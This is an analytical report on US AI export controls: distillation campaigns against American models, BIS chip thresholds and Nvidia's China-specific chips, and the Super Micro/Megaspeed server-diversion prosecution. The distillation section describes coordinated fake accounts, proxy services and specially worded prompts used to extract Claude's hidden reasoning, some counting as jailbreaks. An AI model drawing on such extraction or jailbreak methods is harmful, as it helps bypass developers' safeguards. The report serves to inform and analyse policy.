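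The counts also exclude data obtained indirectly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that such purchases are harder to stop than direct attacks.

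The US government made similar accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a sixth company, StepFun. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

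### How the companies were identified

In February, Anthropic said it had matched internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity on their platforms.

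This is the right kind of evidence, and several independent clues pointing to one company are hard to explain as coincidence. But Anthropic holds most of the evidence, so an outsider who reads a researcher's public profile can't check that it matches the metadata. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls.

The agencies' advisory supports the allegation, although it is unclear how much of its evidence is independent of what the American developers had reported. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. That can't be right as written, because neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 was out by mid-2025, and the advisory itself dates R1's release to early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of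 R1 and V3.

The advisory and Anthropic's September report also describe the targeting of Fable 5 differently. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says the campaigns it found were aimed at its Opus models, and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model. In that case, it says, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The agencies may have had evidence from outside Anthropic's systems.

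### What the accused said and what outsiders can check

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered Anthropic's accusation in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common in the industry. Martindale reports that in September China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

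Tian is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the claim about fake accounts. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Opening accounts with stolen payment cards is fraud, however the model's answers are used. Buying transcripts from a vendor is less clearly fraud, especially if the buyer doesn't know how the vendor got them.

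Outsiders could test some of the claims. A Moonshot customer who saved answers from the period could compare them with answers from a published Kimi model running on independent servers. If Anthropic is right about the forwarding, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service in those months may sometimes have been testing Claude. This matters for claims about what weaker models can do, including the comparison with Kimi that Anthropic used to defend Fable 5 in June.

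It is much harder to tell how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. The 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek in February seem few for a practice the agencies call the core of the company's strategy, though DeepSeek may have taken much more from other American models.

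### Why a false account is not a jailbreak

A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse, whereas a false account gives access to someone the developer meant to exclude. That person may then ask for nothing unusual. In Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as any customer might. The prompt became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

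A classifier that judges one conversation at a time could therefore judge each one correctly and still miss the campaign. The evidence is in payment details, timing and volume. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, for example, each account averaged roughly 850. The remedies are identity checks and bans.

The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation could complain about a blocked request, but they might never notice that their answers had got worse.

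The two kinds of evasion can occur together. Anthropic hides Claude's full internal reasoning partly because it is valuable for training, and some of the accused companies used specially worded prompts to extract it. One company made more than 12,000 requests, most of which failed. The successful ones count as jailbreaks by Anthropic's definition, but they don't show whether Claude would help with a cyberattack.

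### Whether weights are still worth controlling

Supporters of weight controls can argue that distillation is a poor substitute for obtaining the weights. It takes millions of exchanges with the model, which the developer can detect and cut off, and the copy may lack abilities that the prompts didn't draw out. Someone who obtains the weights gets all the model's abilities at once and can take their time removing the safeguards. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so limits on chips also slow it down.

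The opposing view is that rivals can get most of what matters without the weights. If open models are only months behind, a control on weights protects each new model for only those months. The AI Diffusion Rule partly reflected this view by letting the threshold rise with the best open model.

Distillation also exposes a weakness in counting operations. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion. Training a trillion-parameter model on all of them would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the rule's basic threshold. A company could greatly improve a model this way while barely changing its operation count. Anthropic says the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy, and that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the exchanges contained little about either.

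The case for protecting weights is strongest for models the public can't use. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved partners could use, so a rival that wanted those abilities would have had more reason to steal the weights. The benefit is smaller for a model on general sale. Few American developers would knowingly send their best weights to a Chinese competitor even without a rule, so the licence requirement would mainly have burdened legitimate customers in countries such as India and Brazil.

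## Which chips may be sold to China

Limits on chips are meant to make it harder for a rival to build or run a model comparable to those protected by limits on model weights and distillation. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS justifies the chip limits by saying that advanced AI models trained on these chips can help design weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models in order to overtake the American military. In November 2026 the bureau still gave much the same reason, but added cyber-espionage and disinformation.

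Nobody can tell from a chip what kind of model it will train, so BIS uses the chip's performance as a proxy. It requires a licence to export chips above a performance threshold, and it has usually presumed that licences for China will be denied.

### How BIS measures a chip

The line is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints in full. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

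TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The operations are the multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's work. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts both on the same scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Manufacturers often advertise a faster "sparse" speed, which relies on skipping zeros, but the formula uses the ordinary "dense" speed.

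The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a company could sell many small chips, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could connect them to match the power of a chip above it.

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
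| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Another part of the entry covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside AI processors, when it is sold without a processor.

### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, does about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second on a piece of silicon of 814 square millimetres:

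TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

Performance density = 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Both figures are more than three times the limits in 3A090.a. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, uses the same size of silicon but does only 148 trillion operations per second:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 falls below the TPP threshold in b.1 by 32 points, or just over 1%, and below the density threshold in b.2 by about 9%. Nvidia almost certainly designed it to stay under both.

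The density rule explains why Nvidia kept the H20 a full-sized chip and gave up most of its computing power. A much smaller and cheaper chip could have delivered the same performance, but at this TPP any chip of 740 square millimetres or less has a density of at least 3.2 and is subject to export controls.

The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with about 3,350 for the standard H100, and total processing performance (TPP) doesn't take this into account. When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read the model's weights for every token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. With a model of 50 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the H100 could read all 50 gigabytes about 67 times per second and the H20 about 80 times, so the H20 would write slightly faster. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at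 once, because it can then do much more arithmetic each time it reads the weights. For training, the H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100.

A chip can therefore fall well below a threshold meant to limit training and still run finished models very well. This matters more than it did in 2023 because models now generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers use those answers for further training.

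### The chips Nvidia designed around the rules

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt at a chip it could sell to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages that October, set the first performance threshold. It controlled chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

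Nvidia responded by slowing the link between chips. The A800 was an A100 with a link of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its link cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full speed for AI arithmetic. A slower link hinders training because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, but programmers can reduce the delay by having the chips exchange less data or compute while they wait.

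In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test and added performance density. The A800 and H800 then exceeded the limit on processing power alone. BIS also extended the controls to many more countries, and to purchases made elsewhere by companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with these rules.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Sales to China |
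|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Allowed until autumn 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Allowed until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | By licence, case by case since January 2026 |

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its link to other chips, apparently because TPP measures neither. Nvidia had built up stock for Chinese customers and took a $4.5 billion charge, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025), a summary of the company's quarterly filing. The Standard's *AI giant Nvidia beats earnings expectations but shares fall*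 reports that H20 sales dropped by $4 billion in a single quarter.

The government reversed itself within months. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences for H20 sales to China, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were publicly questioning whether the chip was secure and discouraging companies from buying it. In a filing that autumn, Nvidia reported total H20 revenue of only about $50 million under the new licences.

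### The decision to allow the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20, whose sale to China his administration had blocked eight months earlier.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now decides each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B300 exceeds the memory limit, at about 8,000.

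The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- The total processing power of a given chip sold to China and Macau can be at most half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- No military or intelligence body may use the chips, either directly or over the internet. The buyer has to screen its own customers and describe its physical security.
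- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.

The volume limit is half of American sales *of the same chip*, so a chip that Nvidia made only for China would have a limit of zero. A useful side effect is that Nvidia can't repeat the H20 by designing a chip for China with a TPP of 20,999. But the limit isn't based on any estimate of how much computing power would be dangerous for China to have. If American customers had bought two million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send China a million.

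TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the laboratory tests require Nvidia to import the chips into the United States before exporting them to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes a presidential proclamation, effective the same day as the rule, that puts a 25% tariff on such imports. Nvidia couldn't avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, because BIS still applies a presumption of denial to exports to China from abroad. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects its payment through an import tariff.

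Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the change by arguing in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". With its 2022 rule, BIS tried to hold China below a fixed level of performance, but under the January rule it accepts that China will get powerful chips, provided that America has more of them and keeps the newest ones.

### Where the chips are in late 2026

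The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible in mid-July.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Officials had told companies in January that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. In July they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might allow limited purchases for training, according to The Information. They could approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running models.

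In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

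At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H200s would take about 290 days to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold the AI Diffusion Rule used for controlled models, and 100,000 would take about 29 days. At the same percentage of peak speed, 10,000 H20s would take more than five years.

Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the export that Washington regulates had already taken place.

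On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. She also said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, while Nvidia charges about $11,400 for a much weaker workstation card. Either the anonymous estimate is too high, or most of the stockpile doesn't appear in that quarter's China sales, perhaps because Nvidia sold it earlier or to intermediaries elsewhere. Nvidia's forecasts also don't show that sales have ended for good. In August it assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the following quarter, and then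 sold $2.4 billion worth.

B300s and other top Blackwell chips remain barred. Chinese companies have turned to a workstation card, the RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia can export without these restrictions. In BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), Reuters' sources say that the three companies ordered more than three million cards and that total Chinese orders exceeded six million. Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and one source said partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they requested.

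Most of these workstation cards will run trained models, according to Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. This is effectively data-centre work. Entry 3A090 exempts weaker chips based on how the seller designs and markets them, not how the buyer uses them, so a large enough order of workstation cards can supply much of the computing power the entry was meant to restrict.

### Evidence that Chinese developers are short of computing power

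Chinese developers have said fairly consistently that they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. DeepSeek acknowledged in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

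The DeepSeek report is the best evidence of the three because it ties a specific weakness in one model to a specific shortage. An executive in an interview may blame chips for a lag that has other causes.

Prices are consistent with this. By the end of October, an unofficial seller was offering a server with eight H200s for over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan. Kwon notes that Chinese companies had earlier turned down the RTX 6000D, which performs similarly to the RTX PRO 5500, as too expensive for what it did. They have now ordered millions of its successor.

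A high chip price in China doesn't show whose restrictions caused it. The United States would have allowed far more H200s into China in 2026 than the Chinese government did, so the H200's price there partly reflects Chinese policy, along with fast-growing demand for AI. The Blackwell price is better evidence about American controls, because the United States bars those chips regardless of Chinese policy.

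The United States also appears to have far more total computing capacity than China. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters placed about 75% of their performance in the United States and about 15% in China. The survey covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and Chinese operators have reasons not to disclose their clusters. It also sorted clusters by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counted towards Malaysia's total. The gap is probably real, but the controls are only one cause, since American companies also spend much more on data centres.

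### What Chinese progress shows

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the usual counterexample to the claim that chip controls hold back Chinese AI. It came close to the best American models then available, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Training took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the standard estimate, a small fraction of what the largest American models used. Chinese open models have since stayed within months of the best American models.

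However, V3 is weak evidence against the current controls because it doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done with only H20s. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 rule's limits, and it was legal to sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek's success shows that slowing the link between chips was a poor way to limit training, but BIS had already concluded this when it dropped that test.

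Later progress is harder to explain away, but it may have several causes besides good engineering. Chinese developers have distilled American models, rented restricted chips in other countries and in some cases bought smuggled ones. These methods all got round the controls, but they aren't evidence that computing power is unimportant. People who think the controls are failing and those who think they need better enforcement can therefore cite the same models.

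### The case that the controls work with a delay

Supporters of the controls argue that results were always going to take years. Companies keep using the chips they already have and stock up when they expect a ban. In 2023, BIS rejected calls for longer notice periods because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile chips.

The effect of the export controls should also grow over time. A company with a large stock of 2023 chips could train a competitive model in 2024. By 2026, its rivals have newer chips and many more of them, and the company needs computing power to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train models. On this view, the H20 orders, the workstation cards and the complaints from developers are delayed effects of the controls.

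This argument is plausible but hard to rely on, because almost any Chinese success can be attributed to old stocks of chips. It would be more convincing if supporters said in advance how far behind Chinese models should be by a given date. So far, released Chinese models have stayed some months behind, a smaller gap than a fivefold difference in computing power might suggest.

Frequent changes in policy make the argument harder to test, because nobody has yet observed the effects of a steady, well-enforced limit over several years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS as having expanded the controls "in fits and starts" since 2022. A company in Beijing could legally buy the H800 in one year, the H20 in the next, neither in mid-2025, and a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 in 2026.

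### The case that they speed up Chinese chipmaking

People warned that the controls would help Chinese chipmakers before Nvidia began making that argument in earnest. A constituent's comment on the 2022 rule, forwarded by a member of Congress, predicted that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the general concern and intended to keep the controls focused.

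Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said the restrictions had cut the company's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Chinese companies that can't buy chips from Nvidia may buy them from Huawei or another domestic maker, which can spend the money on developing better ones. Programmers who would have written software for Nvidia's chips write it for Chinese ones. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at Emarketer, likewise told The Standard that the restrictions were "fueling domestic chipmaking in China". In October Nvidia was still calling the curbs "outdated", according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

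Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake in this argument, but its point about demand is hard to dispute. It is doubtful whether Chinese companies can make enough chips to meet that demand. Other American controls restrict the machines for making advanced processors and the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and Kwon reports that limited access to equipment is making it hard for China to close the gap. If Chinese factories could already meet the demand, China's largest internet companies would have little reason to order millions of Nvidia's workstation cards.

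China's treatment of the H200 is the closest thing to a test of Nvidia's argument. If American restrictions were the main force behind Chinese chipmaking, lifting them should have weakened it by letting Nvidia win back its customers. Washington lifted them for the H200, but Beijing kept most of the chips out to reduce its dependence on American technology. Nvidia can reply that Beijing fears that dependence because of the controls, which is probably true in part. Even so, selling more chips now would do much less to hold back Chinese chipmakers than Nvidia's argument suggests, because Beijing can limit imports whenever they threaten its own industry. Its July guidance allowed some H200s in for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved as much of the remaining work as possible for domestic processors.

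## The Super Micro and Megaspeed prosecution

A Chinese company that can't get a licence for restricted chips can try to have someone else order them. US prosecutors allege such a scheme in *United States v. Liaw*, the best-documented diversion case so far, which is before the federal court in Manhattan. The case concerns servers that Super Micro, a San Jose company, built around Nvidia's chips. One of the defendants co-founded Super Micro.

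Prosecutors unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026. On 8 December they unsealed a superseding indictment, an updated version that adds a Chinese businessman to the case and names Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company.

### The four men and the charges

| Defendant | Alleged role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, US citizen | Super Micro co-founder, director and senior vice president, who directed a front company's orders | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
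| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, citizen of Taiwan | General manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, who directed orders and interfered with audits | At large |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, citizen of Taiwan | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty, awaiting sentence |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao, 52, Chinese citizen | Financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China | At large, first charged in December |

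Liaw, Chang and Shao are each charged with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), to smuggle goods out of the United States, and to defraud the United States. The first count carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five each. Prosecutors must prove that the defendants agreed to break the law and, for the ECRA count, that they did so wilfully. Because the charges are for conspiracy, prosecutors don't have to trace every server to a building in China.

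Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. In March, prosecutors referred only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Super Micro identified itself the same day. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and dropped Sun as a contractor.

### From the purchase order to China

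Prosecutors call the front company "Company-1" and say only that it is based in Southeast Asia. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route:

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed Company-1's executives to order servers from Super Micro, supposedly for Company-1's own use.
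2. The defendants and those executives produced false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro's staff would approve the sales.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. Company-1 had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes.
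5. The boxes went to places in China that the conspirators had discussed over encrypted messaging apps.

The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, all of which needed a licence for export to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had one. The US government's decision in January 2026 to consider H200 sales case by case doesn't help the defendants, because it came after the alleged shipments and still requires a licence.

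The early stages of the journey could have been legal if Company-1 had really wanted the servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in another case said shipments to Malaysia and Singapore hadn't needed licences at the time. So a genuine sale and a diversion could look identical when the goods left the United States. The case depends on what happened to the servers later and what the defendants knew when they arranged the sales.

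Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often treat this as the value of the goods diverted. Freifeld (2026), for example, describes a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of technology in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The only amount that prosecutors say reached China is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say that "massive quantities" went there over the whole period, so the total could be close to $2.5 billion, but their announcement didn't give one.

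If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, even the smaller amount, $510 million, would buy 1,700 servers with 13,600 chips. If those chips were all H200s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could train a model at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about seven months. These servers would account for only a few weeks of shipments.

### Super Micro's own checks

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the March indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. Chang allegedly helped Company-1 control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have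 enough data-centre space.

A hold is a powerful check because it stops goods before they leave, but it works only if the people who want the sale can't lift it. Liaw was on the board and ran business development. A lease is much weaker evidence, because even a genuine one shows only that a company has rented space, not what it keeps there. An auditor who accepts a copy from the buyer hasn't confirmed even the rental, and calling the landlord would have been a better test.

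Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas, that the defendants staged thousands of these for inspections, and that the real servers had already gone to China. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that one auditor was staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia at the time.

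A count like this shows how many objects look like servers, not whether any of them work, though a figure as exact as 2,107 may suggest a thorough check. Switching on a few machines would have been far more informative, if the auditor chose them. If half the servers had been dummies, a random sample of five would have included at least one dummy about 97% of the time. If nearly all were dummies, testing one or two would probably have been enough.

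The electricity supply is another thing to check. These servers each draw roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so running 2,107 of them would take about 21 megawatts, far more than an ordinary warehouse can supply. Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers, so a lack of power wouldn't have proved that they were fake. But chips lose value quickly, so a customer that leaves thousands of servers in boxes needs a good explanation.

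An accurate count might also have left most of the purchases unexplained. At $300,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth about $630 million, a quarter of Company-1's purchases over the two years. An auditor would have had to compare the count with all of Company-1's orders, wherever it claimed to keep the servers.

### The Commerce inspection of December 2025

The US government made the next check, a post-shipment verification, in which Commerce Department officials visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for the visit by unpacking dummy servers in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. The two men allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them, and EconoTimes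 gives the date as 18 December. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Checking serial numbers is better than counting servers, because each number should match one server in the seller's records, so a row of identical replicas would fail. But a serial number on a sticker doesn't prove which machine it belongs to, because anyone can move the sticker. An identification number read electronically from a working chip would be much harder to fake. The interview had a similar weakness, since it was useful only if the inspectors knew whom they were talking to, and a call to the law firm might have exposed Sun.

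Accounts differ on where the labels came from. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters in March that the video showed workers moving labels from real servers to dummies. The Justice Department did not say this in its announcement, and said the real servers had already gone to China. The difference matters because any real servers still in the warehouse that day had not yet been diverted.

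The Justice Department also doesn't say whether the trick worked, describing it only as an "attempt" to pass the inspection. If the inspectors were fooled, it wasn't for long, because prosecutors filed charges three months later.

The video is strong evidence that Sun prepared fake servers, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason to do so. It is much weaker evidence against Liaw, who does not appear in the scene prosecutors described. It also can't show where the real servers went. Prosecutors need shipping records, the encrypted messages or a witness to prove that.

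### What Sun admitted

Prosecutors gained a potential witness on 8 October 2026, when Sun changed his plea to guilty. He and Liaw had both initially pleaded not guilty, as Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty* reports. Sun admitted the three conspiracy counts charged in March and one count of conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

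Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* noted that any cooperation terms were still undisclosed. EconoTimes later reported that a plea agreement dated 12 November requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

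By pleading guilty, Sun admitted that there was a conspiracy to break export controls and that he joined it. This doesn't necessarily mean he confirmed every figure in the indictment, such as the $2.5 billion in sales or the 2,107 servers.

The plea doesn't prove Liaw's guilt either. A conspiracy needs at least two people, but the other person could have been Chang, a broker or an executive at Company-1. American judges tell jurors not to treat one defendant's guilty plea as evidence against another. Sun's testimony could be much more damaging, because he might describe what Liaw knew and when. Liaw's lawyers would surely point out that Sun hopes for a shorter sentence, so the testimony will be most persuasive where messages or company records support it.

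### What Liaw and Super Micro dispute

Liaw denies the charges and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to begin in November 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro. EconoTimes has since given 3 May 2027 as his next court date. With Chang and Shao at large, Liaw may be the only defendant to stand trial.

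The defendants' messages could be the most important evidence at trial. Prosecutors say the defendants used encrypted apps to discuss where in China to send the servers and how to hide the scheme from compliance staff. Much of the alleged conduct inside Super Micro could be innocent on its own. Sales executives often push for large orders, and Liaw could have argued for lifting a compliance hold because he believed the customer was genuine. That explanation would not be plausible if he discussed delivery addresses in China, so a jury would have to see which messages he wrote or received.

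Super Micro says the accused men deceived it. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, who co-founded the company with Liaw more than 30 years ago, said the allegations had left him "deeply saddened and shocked". The company's independent directors began an investigation with help from an outside law firm and a consultancy. In August the company said its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

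The prosecution's account partly supports Super Micro, because it describes the compliance team as a target of the deception. But the word "current" leaves out anyone who has left, and Liaw was a senior leader until his arrest. The subpoena shows that investigators wanted information from Super Micro, not that the company did anything wrong.

In 2024, after Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned, a board-led investigation also found no evidence that the company had circumvented export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. Prosecutors say Company-1 began buying servers that same year. The scheme may have been too new for the investigators to find, or they may have missed it.

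### Megaspeed's role

The March charges didn't publicly identify the customers behind Company-1. Prosecutors later said the defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged chip smuggling.

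Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that he allegedly used his own companies as fronts to hide whom the orders were for. This would have put another company between Super Micro and the real customer, so a check on the named buyer's ownership would have led to Shao but not necessarily to Megaspeed.

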